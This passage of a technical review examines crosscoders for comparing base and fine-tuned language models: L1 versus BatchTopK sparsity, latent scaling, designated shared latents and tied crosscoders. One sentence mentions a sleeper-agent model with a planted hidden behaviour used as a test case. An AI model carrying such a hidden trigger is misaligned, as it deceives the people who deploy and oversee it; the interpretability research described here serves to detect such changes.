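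A shortage of latents would favor the single shared latent in this case, because it leaves one more free for other concepts. The preference can reverse if the two models use the concept on different but overlapping sets of tokens, a case that Minder and colleagues work through. Suppose the concept occurs in both models on 60 tokens, only in the chat model on another 30, and only in the base model on another 10. The most informative dictionary would have three latents, one for each of these sets. But two exclusive latents can give the same reconstruction if the chat model's latent fires on 90 tokens and the base model's on 70. The table compares the two solutions for $\lambda = 0.4$, with every activation and every nonzero decoder norm equal to 1.

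| Solution | Latents needed | Total L1 penalty | Total activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared and two exclusive latents | 3 | 64 | 100 |
| Two exclusive latents | 2 | 64 | 160 |

The two solutions have the same reconstructions and penalties, so they have the same L1 loss. When latents are scarce, the second solution is better because it uses one fewer latent. Its dictionary contains a latent that seems exclusive to the chat model, but on two thirds of the tokens where that latent fires, the base model represents the same concept in the same direction.

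BatchTopK limits the number of activations, so the second solution leaves 60 fewer for other latents. This favors learning the shared latent but does not guarantee the three-latent solution, which still needs an extra dictionary entry.

### Latent scaling

To find out whether a latent is really exclusive, Minder and colleagues ignore its base decoder vector and measure how much of its fine-tuned direction the base model's activations contain. They call this latent scaling. For latent $i$, they multiply its fine-tuned contribution by a single number $\beta$ and choose the value that best matches the base activations over all tokens $t$:

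$$\beta_i^{B} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_t \lVert \beta f_i(t)\, d_i^{F} - x^{B}(t) \rVert^2 = \frac{\sum_t f_i(t)\; d_i^{F} \cdot x^{B}(t)}{\lVert d_i^{F} \rVert^2 \sum_t f_i(t)^2}$$

This is an ordinary least-squares fit. The numerator is large if the base activation points along the latent's direction on the tokens where the latent fires. The same fit on the fine-tuned activations gives $\beta_i^{F}$. The ratio $\nu_i = \beta_i^{B} / \beta_i^{F}$ is close to 0 for a latent specific to the fine-tuned model and close to 1 for a concept equally present in both models.

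In the shrinkage example, the latent in the last row of the table contributes 0.3 to the fine-tuned reconstruction, while the concept's true strength is 0.2 in the base model and 0.5 in the fine-tuned model. The fits are $0.2/0.3 = 0.67$ and $0.5/0.3 = 1.67$, and their ratio is 0.4, the concept's true relative strength. In the decoupling example, the chat model's latent fires on 90 tokens and the base model carries the concept on 60 of them, which gives a ratio of 0.67. Judged by decoder norms, both latents would have appeared exclusive to the fine-tuned model.

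A crosscoder splits the base activation into a reconstruction and an error, and the two faults leave the concept in different parts. After complete shrinkage the concept is in the error, because no base decoder vector reconstructs it, while after latent decoupling it is in the reconstruction, because other latents put it there. A single ratio doesn't show which fault occurred, so Minder and colleagues repeat the fit on each part. The error ratio $\nu^\varepsilon$ compares the two models' errors, and the reconstruction ratio $\nu^r$ compares their reconstructions. They accept a latent as truly specific to the chat model if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

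The cut-off for reconstructions is probably looser to allow for superposition. A concept that exists only in the chat model can overlap with the directions of other concepts in the base model, which raises the ratio. But the same cut-off also lets some decoupled latents through. If the base model carried the concept on 40 of the 90 tokens instead of 60, the reconstruction ratio would be about 0.44 and the latent would pass. One of the paper's best examples, a latent for questions about the model's own experiences and feelings, is close to this limit, with a reconstruction ratio of 0.43. We cannot tell from the ratio alone whether the base model sometimes uses this concept or merely has others that point in similar directions.

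### The two rules on the same models

Minder and colleagues trained one crosscoder of each kind on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers. Each had 73,728 latents and was trained on 100 million tokens of web text and 100 million of chat logs. They tuned both to about 100 active latents per token so that neither had an advantage in sparsity. They call a latent chat-only or base-only if its decoder norms put it in the outer tenth of their scale.

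| | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 84.4% | 87.6% |
| Chat-only latents | 3,176 | 134 |
| Base-only latents | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared latents | 53,569 | 62,373 |

Latent scaling shows that most of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents are false, although by these counts it appears to find over 20 times as many as the BatchTopK crosscoder. Many of them have reconstruction ratios that overlap with those of ordinary shared latents, which indicates decoupling, and error ratios reach about 0.5, which indicates shrinkage. The BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents have error ratios near zero, and their reconstruction ratios do not overlap with those of the shared latents.

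The fault does not seem specific to one training run. Minder and colleagues also tested the L1 crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had trained independently on the same two models. Its chat-only latents had even higher error ratios, and about 18% of them had ratios within the central 95% range of the shared latents.

The BatchTopK crosscoder has few chat-only latents, but it does not necessarily find fewer real differences. It has no penalty that drives short decoder vectors to zero, so a latent can be largely specific to the chat model and still have a base vector long enough to miss the cut-off. For a fair comparison, Minder and colleagues tested the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the most chat-heavy decoder norms against the 3,176 from L1. More of the BatchTopK latents met the limit for the two ratios, wherever that limit was set.

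Decoder norms were also better at identifying chat-specific latents under BatchTopK. They correlated with the reconstruction ratio at 0.73 and with the error ratio at 0.87, so latents with more lopsided norms tended to be more specific to the chat model. A researcher can therefore rank BatchTopK latents by relative norm and expect those at the top to be mostly real differences, but would need to apply latent scaling first with an L1 crosscoder.

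The base-only column has received much less attention. The drop from 1,437 latents to 5 may be partly due to the chat model's larger activations, which make the base-only cut-off harder to reach. Minder and colleagues did not examine these latents closely, so the experiment provides little evidence about which concepts fine-tuning removed.

False latents were also harder to interpret. Minder and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write a description of each latent from examples of text where it fires. They then scored how well the description distinguished new examples from similar text where the latent does not fire. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents most affected by the two faults scored much lower, while in the BatchTopK crosscoder, scores were about equal across the whole set. Some of the exclusive latents that earlier researchers could not interpret may therefore have been artifacts of the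 penalty, while others may have been polysemantic because of competition.

The BatchTopK latents can be specific. One fires strongly on "When were you scared?" and only about a quarter as strongly on "When are people scared?". Several respond to different reasons for refusing. A latent for harmful instructions fires on a question about building a bomb and stays at zero for a hostile remark about French people, while a latent for stereotypes does the opposite. Other latents fire when the user has stated something false, asked for a summary or requested information the model can't access.

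### Other pairs of models

Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on four more pairs. Two were the base and chat versions of Llama 3 models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The other two, which involved narrower fine-tuning, were a Gemma chat model before and after medical training and a small reasoning model before and after extended reinforcement learning. Across all five pairs, between 49.5% and 98.3% of the latents classified as exclusive to the fine-tuned model were misclassified with L1 crosscoders, compared with at most 13.4% with BatchTopK.

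On the medical and reasoning pairs, however, the BatchTopK crosscoders had no such latents. This training may have only adjusted concepts that the models already had, in which case zero is the right answer. But real differences could also have been left out of the dictionary, or their latents could have kept base vectors slightly too long for the cut-off. A crosscoder with no false exclusive latents can still miss true ones, and latent scaling cannot detect those because it only tests latents in the dictionary. Kassem and colleagues, who study narrow fine-tuning, nevertheless chose BatchTopK over the L1 penalty to avoid shrinkage and decoupling.

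### Patching the base model

Latent scaling tests whether a direction is present in the base model's activations, but not whether it affects what the chat model writes. Minder and colleagues tested the effect on output by patching, which means replacing a model's activation with another one partway through its computation. They took the base model's activation at the middle layer, added the contributions of selected latents from the chat decoder, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. If the selected latents carry the important differences, the predictions should become close to those of the unmodified chat model.

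Minder and colleagues measured the difference between the two sets of predictions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The starting point is the divergence with a plain base activation and no latents added. The test used 512 conversations in which the chat model had written the responses. They report results for whole responses and for the second to tenth tokens. The divergence was more than three times as high on these early tokens, where the chat model determines how it will respond, as on whole responses.

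Replacing the base model's whole reconstruction with the chat model's, while keeping the base model's error, shows how much a crosscoder's latents can reduce the divergence at most. This replacement lowered the divergence by 59% over whole responses and by 78% over the early tokens, with almost identical results for the L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders. The sparsity rule therefore made little difference to how much of the behavior the crosscoders captured. It mainly affected whether the decoder norms could be used to identify the latents responsible.

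To show this, Minder and colleagues ranked the 3,176 latents from each crosscoder by decoder norm and patched in each half separately. On the early tokens, the top half of the BatchTopK latents lowered the divergence by 50% and the bottom half by only 6%. The top 1,588 latents, about 2% of the dictionary, thus produced nearly two thirds of the reduction from the complete replacement. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents with the most extreme norms did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse. When ranked by latent scaling instead, the top half of the L1 latents almost matched the BatchTopK result on the early tokens. An already trained L1 crosscoder is therefore still usable, as long as its user re-ranks the latents this way.

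Much of this effect may come from the special tokens that separate the turns of a conversation. In another patch, Minder and colleagues used no latents and inserted the chat model's own activations at those tokens. This brought the predictions as close to the chat model's as the most chat-specific half of the latents did, or slightly closer. The experiment does not separate the latents that fire mainly on these tokens from those for refusal or false information, but the first group makes up 40% of the chat-only latents and may account for more of the 50% reduction.

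The reconstruction error also contains much of the difference between the models. When Minder and colleagues kept the base model's reconstruction and inserted the chat model's error, the divergence over whole responses fell slightly more than when they replaced all the latents. The two reductions add up to more than 100%, so they are not shares of a whole, but they show that a researcher who read every latent would still miss much of what makes the chat model behave differently. On the early tokens, replacing the latents worked much better, and inserting the error was less than half as effective. The crosscoders seem to capture how the chat model begins a response better than how it continues.

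### The remaining preference for shared latents

BatchTopK removes most of the false exclusive latents, but it also makes it harder for true ones to activate. The ranking uses the sum of the decoder norms, so a latent for a concept with strength 0.6 in each model scores 1.2 and ranks above a latent for a concept with strength 1.0 in only one. But if both latents fit their concepts perfectly, the shared one lowers the squared error by only $0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72$, while the exclusive one lowers it by 1.0. In this example, the rule selects the latent that reduces the error less.

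Minder and colleagues tested two alternatives. One ranks latents by the norm of their two concatenated decoder vectors. The shared concept's score is then $\sqrt{0.72}$, or about 0.85, so the exclusive concept ranks higher and is kept. This should remove the excess preference for shared latents, but the resulting crosscoder did not find more latents that passed latent scaling.

The second alternative selects latents separately for each model, ranking them by activation multiplied by that model's decoder norm alone. Shared latents then gain no advantage in selection from being used by both models. This produced more chat-only latents, but more of them were decoupled, and the number that passed again did not rise. Minder and colleagues conclude that the preference for shared latents helps prevent false exclusive ones.

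In the decoupling example, the solution with one shared and two exclusive latents uses 100 activations under a common limit, while the solution with only two exclusive latents uses 160. Under separate limits, both solutions use 90 of the chat model's activations and 70 of the base model's, so the rule can't distinguish between them, which is the same weakness that the L1 penalty has.

These results come from chat training, which changes a model broadly. For narrow fine-tuning, Kassem and colleagues argue that the relevant differences are too rare and too small to compete for the limited activation slots, which repeatedly go to shared latents. The zero counts on the medical and reasoning pairs fit this argument but do not prove it. A possible remedy is to give shared latents a separate, larger activation limit.

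The encoder probably adds to the preference for shared concepts, but this is inferred from the formulas, since no experiment has isolated its effect. A crosscoder adds or averages its inputs from the two models. Suppose a latent starts with the same weights for both models, as in Minder and colleagues' training. A concept with strength $s$ in both models then produces an averaged input of $s$, while one found only in the chat model produces $s/2$. At the start of training, an exclusive concept must therefore be twice as strong as a shared one to activate a latent equally.

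Training can correct the activation by increasing the chat model's encoder weights. But an exclusive latent must also lose its base decoder vector, which starts out as long as the chat decoder vector, and BatchTopK has no penalty to shorten it. The vector shortens only because it adds error to the base reconstruction whenever the latent fires. Even after the vector is gone, the exclusive latent's score includes one decoder norm, while a shared latent's includes two, so the concept still has to be twice as strong to rank equally.

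If this is right, exclusive latents should develop slowly and seldom become completely exclusive. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's synthetic experiments, the crosscoder learned exclusive concepts late, which fits the first prediction. They also used a standard BatchTopK crosscoder to compare two unrelated models, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Llama's share of the decoder norms averaged only 0.89 in the 500 latents that leaned most toward it, which fits the second prediction. Competition for latents could also produce both results, so they don't show how much the encoder contributes. Training the same crosscoder from unequal starting weights would be a simple way to find out.

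### New concepts and new uses of old ones

Even a latent that passes every test may not represent a new concept. Suppose the base model already has a direction for refusal, which is active when the model reads a story about a character refusing to do something. Chat training might leave the direction unchanged but make it active on harmful requests too. A latent that fires only on those requests would have a base decoder vector near zero and low ratios, because the base model does not activate the direction on those tokens. The measurements would be the same if chat training had created the direction.

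Minder and colleagues consider this a significant limitation and say crosscoders have no mechanism for making the distinction. Latent scaling can't make it either, because the fit only uses tokens on which the latent fires. A researcher could look for other text on which the base model uses the same direction, for instance by searching for base-model latents that point the same way.

It is also unclear how far the results extend to other settings. Minder and colleagues studied only the middle layers of models with at most 8 billion parameters, and did not test how dictionary width or the number of active latents affects the results. The calculations for shrinkage and decoupling don't depend on model size or layer, so L1 crosscoders should have both faults in other models and layers too. But a much larger model could well differ in how many latents are affected and in how easy the remaining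 ones are to interpret.

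## Separate sparsity settings for shared and exclusive latents

Training a DSF crosscoder requires choosing what fraction of the dictionary to designate as shared and how much more freely the designated latents may fire than the ordinary ones. Researchers set the second through either a lower L1 penalty or a larger number of active latents. In published work, the shared fraction ranges from 4% to 20% of the dictionary, and the penalty on designated latents ranges from a tenth to seven tenths of the ordinary penalty. None of the teams that chose these values tested which ones recover known differences between a real base model and its fine-tuned version.

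### Too little room and too much

If there are too few designated shared latents, the most valuable shared concepts fill them, and the other shared concepts still compete with exclusive concepts for ordinary latents. Giving the designated latents a sparsity penalty close to the ordinary one has a similar effect, because they then fire too rarely to absorb much shared content. In both cases, exclusive latents stay dense, and some still describe content that both models have.

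A set that is too large or too cheap can absorb real differences. Suppose a concept has strength $s$ in the fine-tuned model and is absent from the base model. An exclusive latent that represents it lowers the loss by $(s - \lambda_o/2)^2$. A designated latent, firing at about half strength as described earlier, lowers the loss by $2(s/2 - \rho\lambda_o/4)^2$, where $\rho$ is the penalty ratio $\lambda_s/\lambda_o$. With $\lambda_o = 0.4$, as in the earlier examples, the designated latent gives the lower loss for any concept weaker than these values:

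| Penalty ratio | Strength below which the shared set wins |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 0.59 |
| 0.7 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 |

At a ratio of 0.1, a difference of strength 0.5 lowers the loss by 0.115 through a designated latent and by 0.09 through an exclusive one. The exclusive latent lowers the loss more when the difference is stronger than 0.63.

A designated shared latent lowers the loss by 0.48 if the same concept has strength 0.5 in both models, so differences between the models should enter the shared set mainly when it has latents to spare. A steep discount on the sparsity penalty is therefore less risky for a small set than for a large one. Narrow fine-tuning tends to produce weak differences, which are the most at risk of entering the set.

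### From a lower penalty to a larger k

BatchTopK has no sparsity penalty to lower for the designated latents, so Jiralerspong and Bricken instead allow a larger number of them to be active, as do Kassem and colleagues. Because the designated and ordinary latents have separate limits, activating a designated latent doesn't reduce the number of ordinary latents that can be active. This removes part of BatchTopK's bias toward shared latents, but shared latents within the ordinary set still tend to rank above exclusive ones.

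The two methods are not equivalent, because the same penalty ratio can correspond to very different multipliers of $k$. With an L1 penalty, the penalty weight is fixed and the number of activations depends on the data, whereas BatchTopK fixes that number, so the data determine how strong an activation must be to be kept. In the earlier example, an ordinary shared latent stayed off below a strength of 0.2, and a designated latent with a penalty ratio of 0.1 stayed off below 0.01. If the concept's strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the designated latent fires on 99% of the concept's occurrences and the ordinary one on 80%, so the lower penalty makes it fire 1.2 times as often. If most occurrences are weak, with strengths following an exponential distribution with mean 0.1, the designated latent fires on 90% of them and the ordinary one on 14%, so the lower penalty makes it fire almost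 seven times as often.

The methods also differ on text that the two models process almost identically. Under L1, the ordinary latents can be almost entirely inactive on such text if the designated ones already explain the models' activations. BatchTopK still keeps a fixed number of ordinary latent activations per batch, and when there are few differences to describe, most of them will represent shared content. A researcher therefore can't treat the ordinary latents as a list of differences and still has to sort them by relative decoder norm.

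An L1 discount makes the activations of the designated shared latents more accurate, because the penalty shrinks them less. A larger $k$ does not have this effect, because BatchTopK does not shrink the activations it keeps.

### A budget for 20,480 latents

For some of their Llama models, Kassem and colleagues used dictionaries of 20,480 latents and designated 20% of the latents (4,096) as shared, leaving 16,384 ordinary ones. They used a base $k$ of 200 and a multiplier of 2 for the shared set. "Twice the $k$" could mean twice the designated set's proportional part of the 200 activations, or twice the whole 200.

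| Rule | Designated latents active per token | Ordinary latents active per token | Designated density | Ordinary density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No multiplier, equal densities | 40 | 160 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Double the proportional part | 80 | 160 | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Double the whole base $k$ | 400 | 200 | 9.8% | 1.2% |

Jiralerspong and Bricken describe their multiplier as controlling how much denser the shared set can be, which fits the proportional rule. Kassem and colleagues write that the shared set gets the larger budget, which is true only if the whole base $k$ doubles. But their reconstructions suggest a smaller total. On a Llama model fine-tuned on reckless advice about extreme sports, their crosscoder explained 80.5% of the variance, compared with 79.3% for a plain BatchTopK crosscoder with $k = 200$ and 81.6% with $k = 400$. With 600 active latents, it would probably beat both, unless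 its additional loss on the difference between the models greatly reduces its accuracy. It is worth checking the code before copying the setting, because the two rules give shared densities that differ by a factor of five.

The choice of rule also determines whether the fraction and the multiplier can be set independently. If the designated set always gets 400 activations, shrinking it to 5% of the dictionary leaves 1,024 latents that each fire on 39% of tokens on average, too often to plausibly represent single concepts. Under the proportional rule, they fire on 2% of tokens on average, regardless of the set's size.

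Kassem and colleagues settled on 20% because smaller fractions left more dead latents (those that had not fired in the last 10 million training tokens), especially among the ordinary ones. This makes some sense if the ordinary set has a fixed budget, because a smaller designated set then spreads the same 200 activations over more ordinary latents. Even at 20%, between 8% and 64% of their crosscoders' latents were dead across the fine-tuned models they report on.

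### What the published values were tuned for

| Source | Models compared | Designated share | Setting for the shared set | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra-Sharma and colleagues | Base and helpful-only; helpful-only and sleeper agent | About 10,000 of 250,000 (4%) | 0.1 to 0.2 times the penalty | Similar densities for exclusive and shared latents |
| Jiralerspong and Bricken | Two artificial models | 10% | 2 times the $k$ | Recovery of known synthetic concepts |
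| Kassem and colleagues | Models before and after narrow fine-tuning | 20% | 2 times the $k$ | Fewer dead latents (for the share) |
| Chaudhari and colleagues | Mixture-of-experts and dense | Not stated | About 0.7 times the penalty | Reconstruction and separation of model-specific latents |

Similar densities are a reasonable sign that exclusive latents no longer have to cover too much, but not that they cover the right things. Shared latents with a low sparsity penalty could absorb the weaker differences and still leave the exclusive latents with the expected density. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had a model with a planted behavior, the sleeper agent, but they do not report how much of that behavior the crosscoder recovered at each ratio.

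Jiralerspong and Bricken are the only ones in the table who tuned a setting against known concepts. They tried multipliers of 1.5, 2, 3 and 4, and 2 gave the best recovery. The best value fell inside the range, which fits the idea that a shared set can be either too restricted or too free. But they define the recovery rate over all 2,048 synthetic concepts, and only 102 were exclusive to one model. If they used that overall rate for the sweep, the choice of 2 mostly reflects how well the crosscoder learned shared concepts. The sweep also used their synthetic DSF setup, in which tied vectors fit shared concepts poorly, so a larger multiplier might work better for a pair of fine-tuned models. They did not tune the 10% share, which they describe as following Anthropic's method, although Anthropic's share was about 4%.

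Other researchers have since adopted designated latents as a standard part of the method. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) compared instruction-tuned models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with versions trained further, by six methods, on data that mark some responses as better than others. They designated 6% of the latents as shared, with 400 active latents in total. They counted how many latents each training method leaves shared, rotates or weakens, and those counts could change with the number of designated latents and how freely they can activate.

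### A mixture-of-experts model against a dense one

Chaudhari and colleagues arrived at the ratio of 0.7 using two small models they trained from scratch. Both models were trained for two passes over the same billion tokens, split equally among scientific papers, code and simple English stories, and used the same number of parameters per token. The crosscoder was trained on the output of the third of their five layers. With Anthropic's ratio of 0.1 to 0.2, too many latents fired and the reconstructions were poor. A ratio of about 0.7 worked better, and with BatchTopK the crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance.

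Chaudhari and colleagues suspect that the shared set needed a heavier penalty because separately trained models have less similar activations. The arithmetic of tied vectors supports this. Suppose both models represent a concept with strength 0.5, and compare an ordinary latent, which has a separate vector for each model, with a designated latent:

| Directions in the two models | Loss reduction, ordinary latent | Designated, ratio 0.1 | Designated, ratio 0.7 |
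|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Identical | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.37 |

When the directions are perpendicular, the designated latent fits neither model well. At a ratio of 0.1, its sparsity penalty is so low that the crosscoder learns to use it anyway, while at 0.7 the crosscoder learns to use the ordinary latent. When the directions are identical, the designated latent is the right choice, and the crosscoder learns to use it at both ratios. Most shared concepts in a base model and its fine-tune are close to this second case, so the low ratio does little harm there, and a ratio of 0.7 would mainly make the shared set absorb less. This is a good reason not to carry 0.7 over to such a pair.

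Chaudhari and colleagues classed 18,940 latents in the final dictionary as shared (82%), 3,226 as specific to the dense model (14%) and 910 as specific to the mixture-of-experts model (4%). These counts depend heavily on the cut-offs, because the relative norms did not form the three clear clusters that appear in fine-tuned pairs. The cut-offs were loose, at 0.3 and 0.7 on the scale of Minder and colleagues, so a latent counted as "dense-only" if its vector for the mixture-of-experts model was less than 60% as long as its vector for the dense one. Many of these latents may contribute substantially to both models, and a general difference in activation scale could have produced part of the imbalance.

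Anthropic's method for choosing the ratio would also have been hard to apply here. One exclusive group was denser than the shared latents and the other was less dense, so matching one group's density to that of the shared latents could have moved the other's further away.

### Penalizing the exclusive latents

Researchers can also change the balance between shared and exclusive latents by penalizing the exclusive ones. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) tried this on a real fine-tuned pair, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and a version trained with reinforcement learning to call external tools. They used Dedicated Feature Crosscoders (DFCs), which designate in advance the latents that may serve only one model. In half of their 36 DFCs, they kept the usual limit on active latents and added an L1 penalty on the exclusive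 ones.

They then replaced the trained model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction and counted how often the model named a correct tool on 100 prompts. The unmodified model did so on 19% of them, and surprisingly, every reconstruction improved on this. The table gives the average improvement in percentage points. The 3% row and the last column are calculated from their results for individual runs.

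| Exclusive share per model | Without penalty | With penalty | Matched pairs in which the penalty hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 28.2 | 26.8 | 3 of 6 |
| 5% | 34.8 | 25.8 | 5 of 6 |
| 10% | 35.2 | 32.0 | 3 of 6 |

Shportko and colleagues conclude that the penalty pushes information about tool use back into the shared latents. The averages are consistent with this, but individual runs vary so much that only the 5% row shows a consistent effect. In the published loss, the added term also covers the shared latents, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of penalizing the exclusive ones. If information about tools had moved into the shared latents, the base model's reconstruction should have benefited too. At the 5% share, however, the base model's average improvement barely changed, from 4.2 points without the penalty to 4.7 with it. The penalty may instead have made the crosscoder worse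 at representing tool use.

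## When the same concept appears as two exclusive latents

A researcher who counts exclusive latents assumes each one represents a separate difference between the models. This assumption fails if a base-only latent and a fine-tuned-only latent represent the same concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken found such pairs of mirror latents in preliminary trials on base models and their fine-tunes.

The first hint that one concept can appear as two exclusive latents came from counting each model's exclusive latents. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues consistently found nearly equal numbers for the two models, although one might expect fine-tuning to add more than it removes. The exclusive latents they could interpret were also similar across the two models. When they compared a base model with an assistant, both models had exclusive latents that fired on text about chatbot behavior. This symmetry persisted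 after they added designated shared latents.

### Equal numbers and similar content

In Gemma 2 2B, most exclusive latents belong to the chat model. Kissane and colleagues (2024) noted this asymmetry in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, and Minder and colleagues found it again when they recounted the same crosscoder's exclusive latents with their own cut-offs.

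| Crosscoder | Fine-tuned only | Base only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, L1 | 4,000 to 5,000 | 4,000 to 5,000 | About 1 |
| Gemma, L1, Kissane and colleagues' count | About 225 | About 60 | 3.8 |
| The same crosscoder, Minder and colleagues' count | 265 | 98 | 2.7 |
| Gemma, L1, Minder and colleagues | 3,176 | 1,437 | 2.2 |
| Gemma, BatchTopK, Minder and colleagues | 134 | 5 | 27 |

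The chat model's larger activations probably inflate the last two ratios. The larger activations are unlikely to explain the replication's asymmetry, because Kissane and colleagues rescaled both models' activations before training.

Base-only and chat-only latents with similar content do appear in Gemma. Kissane and colleagues show a base-only latent that seems to fire when the assistant starts responding to an instruction, and a chat-only latent that fires at the end of an instruction, often just before the response starts. The two fire at nearly the same point in a conversation. But the researchers looked at only a handful of latents and picked the most interesting ones.

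In their L1 crosscoder for Gemma, Minder and colleagues compared the chat decoder vector of every chat-only latent with the base decoder vector of every base-only latent, and found 109 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9. At most 8% of the base-only latents can belong to such a pair, so near-identical latents account for few of the exclusive ones.

A looser resemblance seems to be common. In *Tied Crosscoder* (2025), Aranguri looked for each exclusive latent's nearest neighbor in a standard crosscoder before proposing a new design for this problem (discussed below). Chat-only latents tended to have a closer match among the shared and base-only latents than shared latents had among all other latents.

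Minder and colleagues also measured whether the two latents in a pair fire together. They took the tokens on which at least one latent exceeded 70% of the pair's highest activation, and computed the fraction of these tokens on which the other stayed below 30%. This score is 0 if the two always fire strongly together and 1 if they never do. About 60% of the pairs fired mainly in different contexts, and some almost never fired together.

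When a base-only latent and a fine-tuned-only latent for the same concept fire on the same text, they are one shared concept split in two, and neither is a difference between the models. The L1 loss allows this split, which is called latent decoupling. When the two latents fire on different text, the models do differ, because they represent the concept in the same direction but use it in different places. The list of exclusive latents still counts that concept twice, which makes it look as if fine-tuning removed one concept and added another.

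Minder and colleagues found no chat-only latent in the BatchTopK crosscoder with a similarly close match among the base-only and shared latents. This fits their argument that BatchTopK discourages decoupling, but the crosscoder had only 134 chat-only latents, so there were also far fewer chances for a match.

### Possible causes of the symmetry

The crosscoder doesn't seem to produce equal numbers of exclusive latents by itself. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues generated synthetic activations from factors that were either fully shared or fully exclusive, the numbers of exclusive latents followed the true proportions. Because of this result and the asymmetry in Gemma, they suspected that the equal numbers came from something particular to their own models or training setup.

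They first suspected the training text, because a large proportion of it was conversations between a human and an assistant, which might bring out chatbot-like latents in both models. To test this, they trained a crosscoder on pretraining text without chat transcripts. The number of exclusive latents fell by about 20%, but the split between the two models remained just as balanced, so chat transcripts explain some of the exclusive latents but not the symmetry.

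Fine-tuning may also change when a concept is active. For example, a base model's concept of an assistant refusing a request may, after fine-tuning, also activate on the content of the user's prompt. To simulate this, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues drew synthetic factors from a common pool and gave each one a co-activation probability. A factor with probability 1 always occurred in both models together, while one with probability 0 occurred in each model independently. The crosscoder represented factors with low co-activation probabilities as exclusive latents, in equal numbers for each model.

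Each concept split into two exclusive latents adds one latent to each model's count, so many split concepts tend to make the two counts similar. Suppose a dictionary contains 4,000 split concepts, 200 concepts that only the base model has and 500 that only the fine-tuned model has. The base model then has 4,200 exclusive latents and the fine-tuned model has 4,500, even though fine-tuning added two and a half times as many concepts as it removed.

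The synthetic experiment shows that this mechanism could produce the symmetry, but not that real models contain enough such concepts to account for it. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues say only that the mechanism plausibly explains part of what they saw. The experiment also doesn't explain why Claude would have so many more of these concepts, relative to other exclusive latents, than Gemma.

Aranguri used real models to test a related idea, that fine-tuning changes which concepts occur together. The experiment used about 1,000 passages that stop just before the word "blue" and 1,000 that stop just before "green". Aranguri fine-tuned one copy of Gemma 2 2B to predict the correct color and another to predict the wrong color half the time, which links the two concepts more closely. A standard crosscoder trained on these two copies learned an exclusive latent for each copy, and both latents promoted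 the words "blue" and "green". Their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97.

This is a clear mirror pair, but both models in the comparison were fine-tuned. Aranguri also compared the color-swapping copy with the original Gemma, which is the kind of comparison most crosscoder users make. There, the crosscoder learned a blue-green latent exclusive to the fine-tuned copy but none exclusive to the base model. The closest match to that latent was a shared latent, with a similarity of 0.91. The concept was still in the dictionary twice, but searching only the base-exclusive latents would have missed the duplicate.

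Some evidence also suggests that ordinary chat training links concepts in this way. Aranguri used existing sparse autoencoders for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 9B to identify two groups of latents in each. One group was more active on 84 prompts that invite a refusal than on 84 that invite agreement, and the other was more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. The overlap (latents in both groups divided by latents in either) was 0.19 in the base model and 0.39 in the chat model, which fits the idea that chat training ties refusal to harm. But the two autoencoders are separate dictionaries, so part of the gap may come from how each one happened to divide up the concepts, and Aranguri acknowledges that there could be other explanations.

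### The tied crosscoder

If the models use the same concept at different times, a standard crosscoder is badly suited to representing it, because both models share each latent's activation. Aranguri's tied crosscoder allows the activation to differ between the models. It arranges latents in groups of three, one shared, one for the base model and one for the fine-tuned model, each with its own encoder weights. With $h$ as the two models' activations joined into one vector, the latents of group $i$ are

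$$f_i^{S} = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i^{S} \cdot h), \qquad f_i^{B} = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i^{B} \cdot h), \qquad f_i^{F} = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i^{F} \cdot h)$$

The whole group has just two decoder vectors, one per model:

$$\hat{x}^{B} = \sum_i (f_i^{S} + f_i^{B})\, d_i^{B}, \qquad \hat{x}^{F} = \sum_i (f_i^{S} + f_i^{F})\, d_i^{F}$$

"Tied" therefore has a different meaning here than in a DSF crosscoder, where it forces $d_i^{B}$ and $d_i^{F}$ to be equal. In a tied crosscoder, the shared latent uses the same base vector as the base latent and the same fine-tuned vector as the fine-tuned latent, but these two vectors can differ from each other. If the shared latent never fires, the other two behave like unrelated exclusive latents.

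As with latent decoupling, an ordinary L1 penalty would not favor the shared latent over the other two. Aranguri therefore multiplies the penalty on the two model-specific latents by a factor $\eta$ greater than 1:

$$\lambda \sum_i \left[ f_i^{S} \left( \lVert d_i^{B} \rVert + \lVert d_i^{F} \rVert \right) + \eta \left( f_i^{B} \lVert d_i^{B} \rVert + f_i^{F} \lVert d_i^{F} \rVert \right) \right]$$

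With $\eta = 2$, the value Aranguri used, a concept active in both models incurs half the penalty through one shared latent that it does through two exclusive latents.

Aranguri counts how often each latent in a group fires, then computes the ratio of fine-tuned firings to shared firings and the ratio of base firings to shared firings. If both ratios are near zero, the models use the concept on the same text. If the fine-tuned ratio is high, the fine-tuned model also uses the concept in many places where the base model does not.

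### A refusal concept in three designs

In this example the concept is refusal, and the token counts are the same as in the earlier decoupling example. Both models represent refusal in the same direction, with strength 1. It is active in both models on 60 tokens, such as when a character in a story declines an invitation. It is active only in the chat model on another 30 tokens, which follow harmful requests, and only in the base model on another 10.

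| Design | Latents for refusal, with tokens on which they fire | What the usual statistics show |
|---|---|---|
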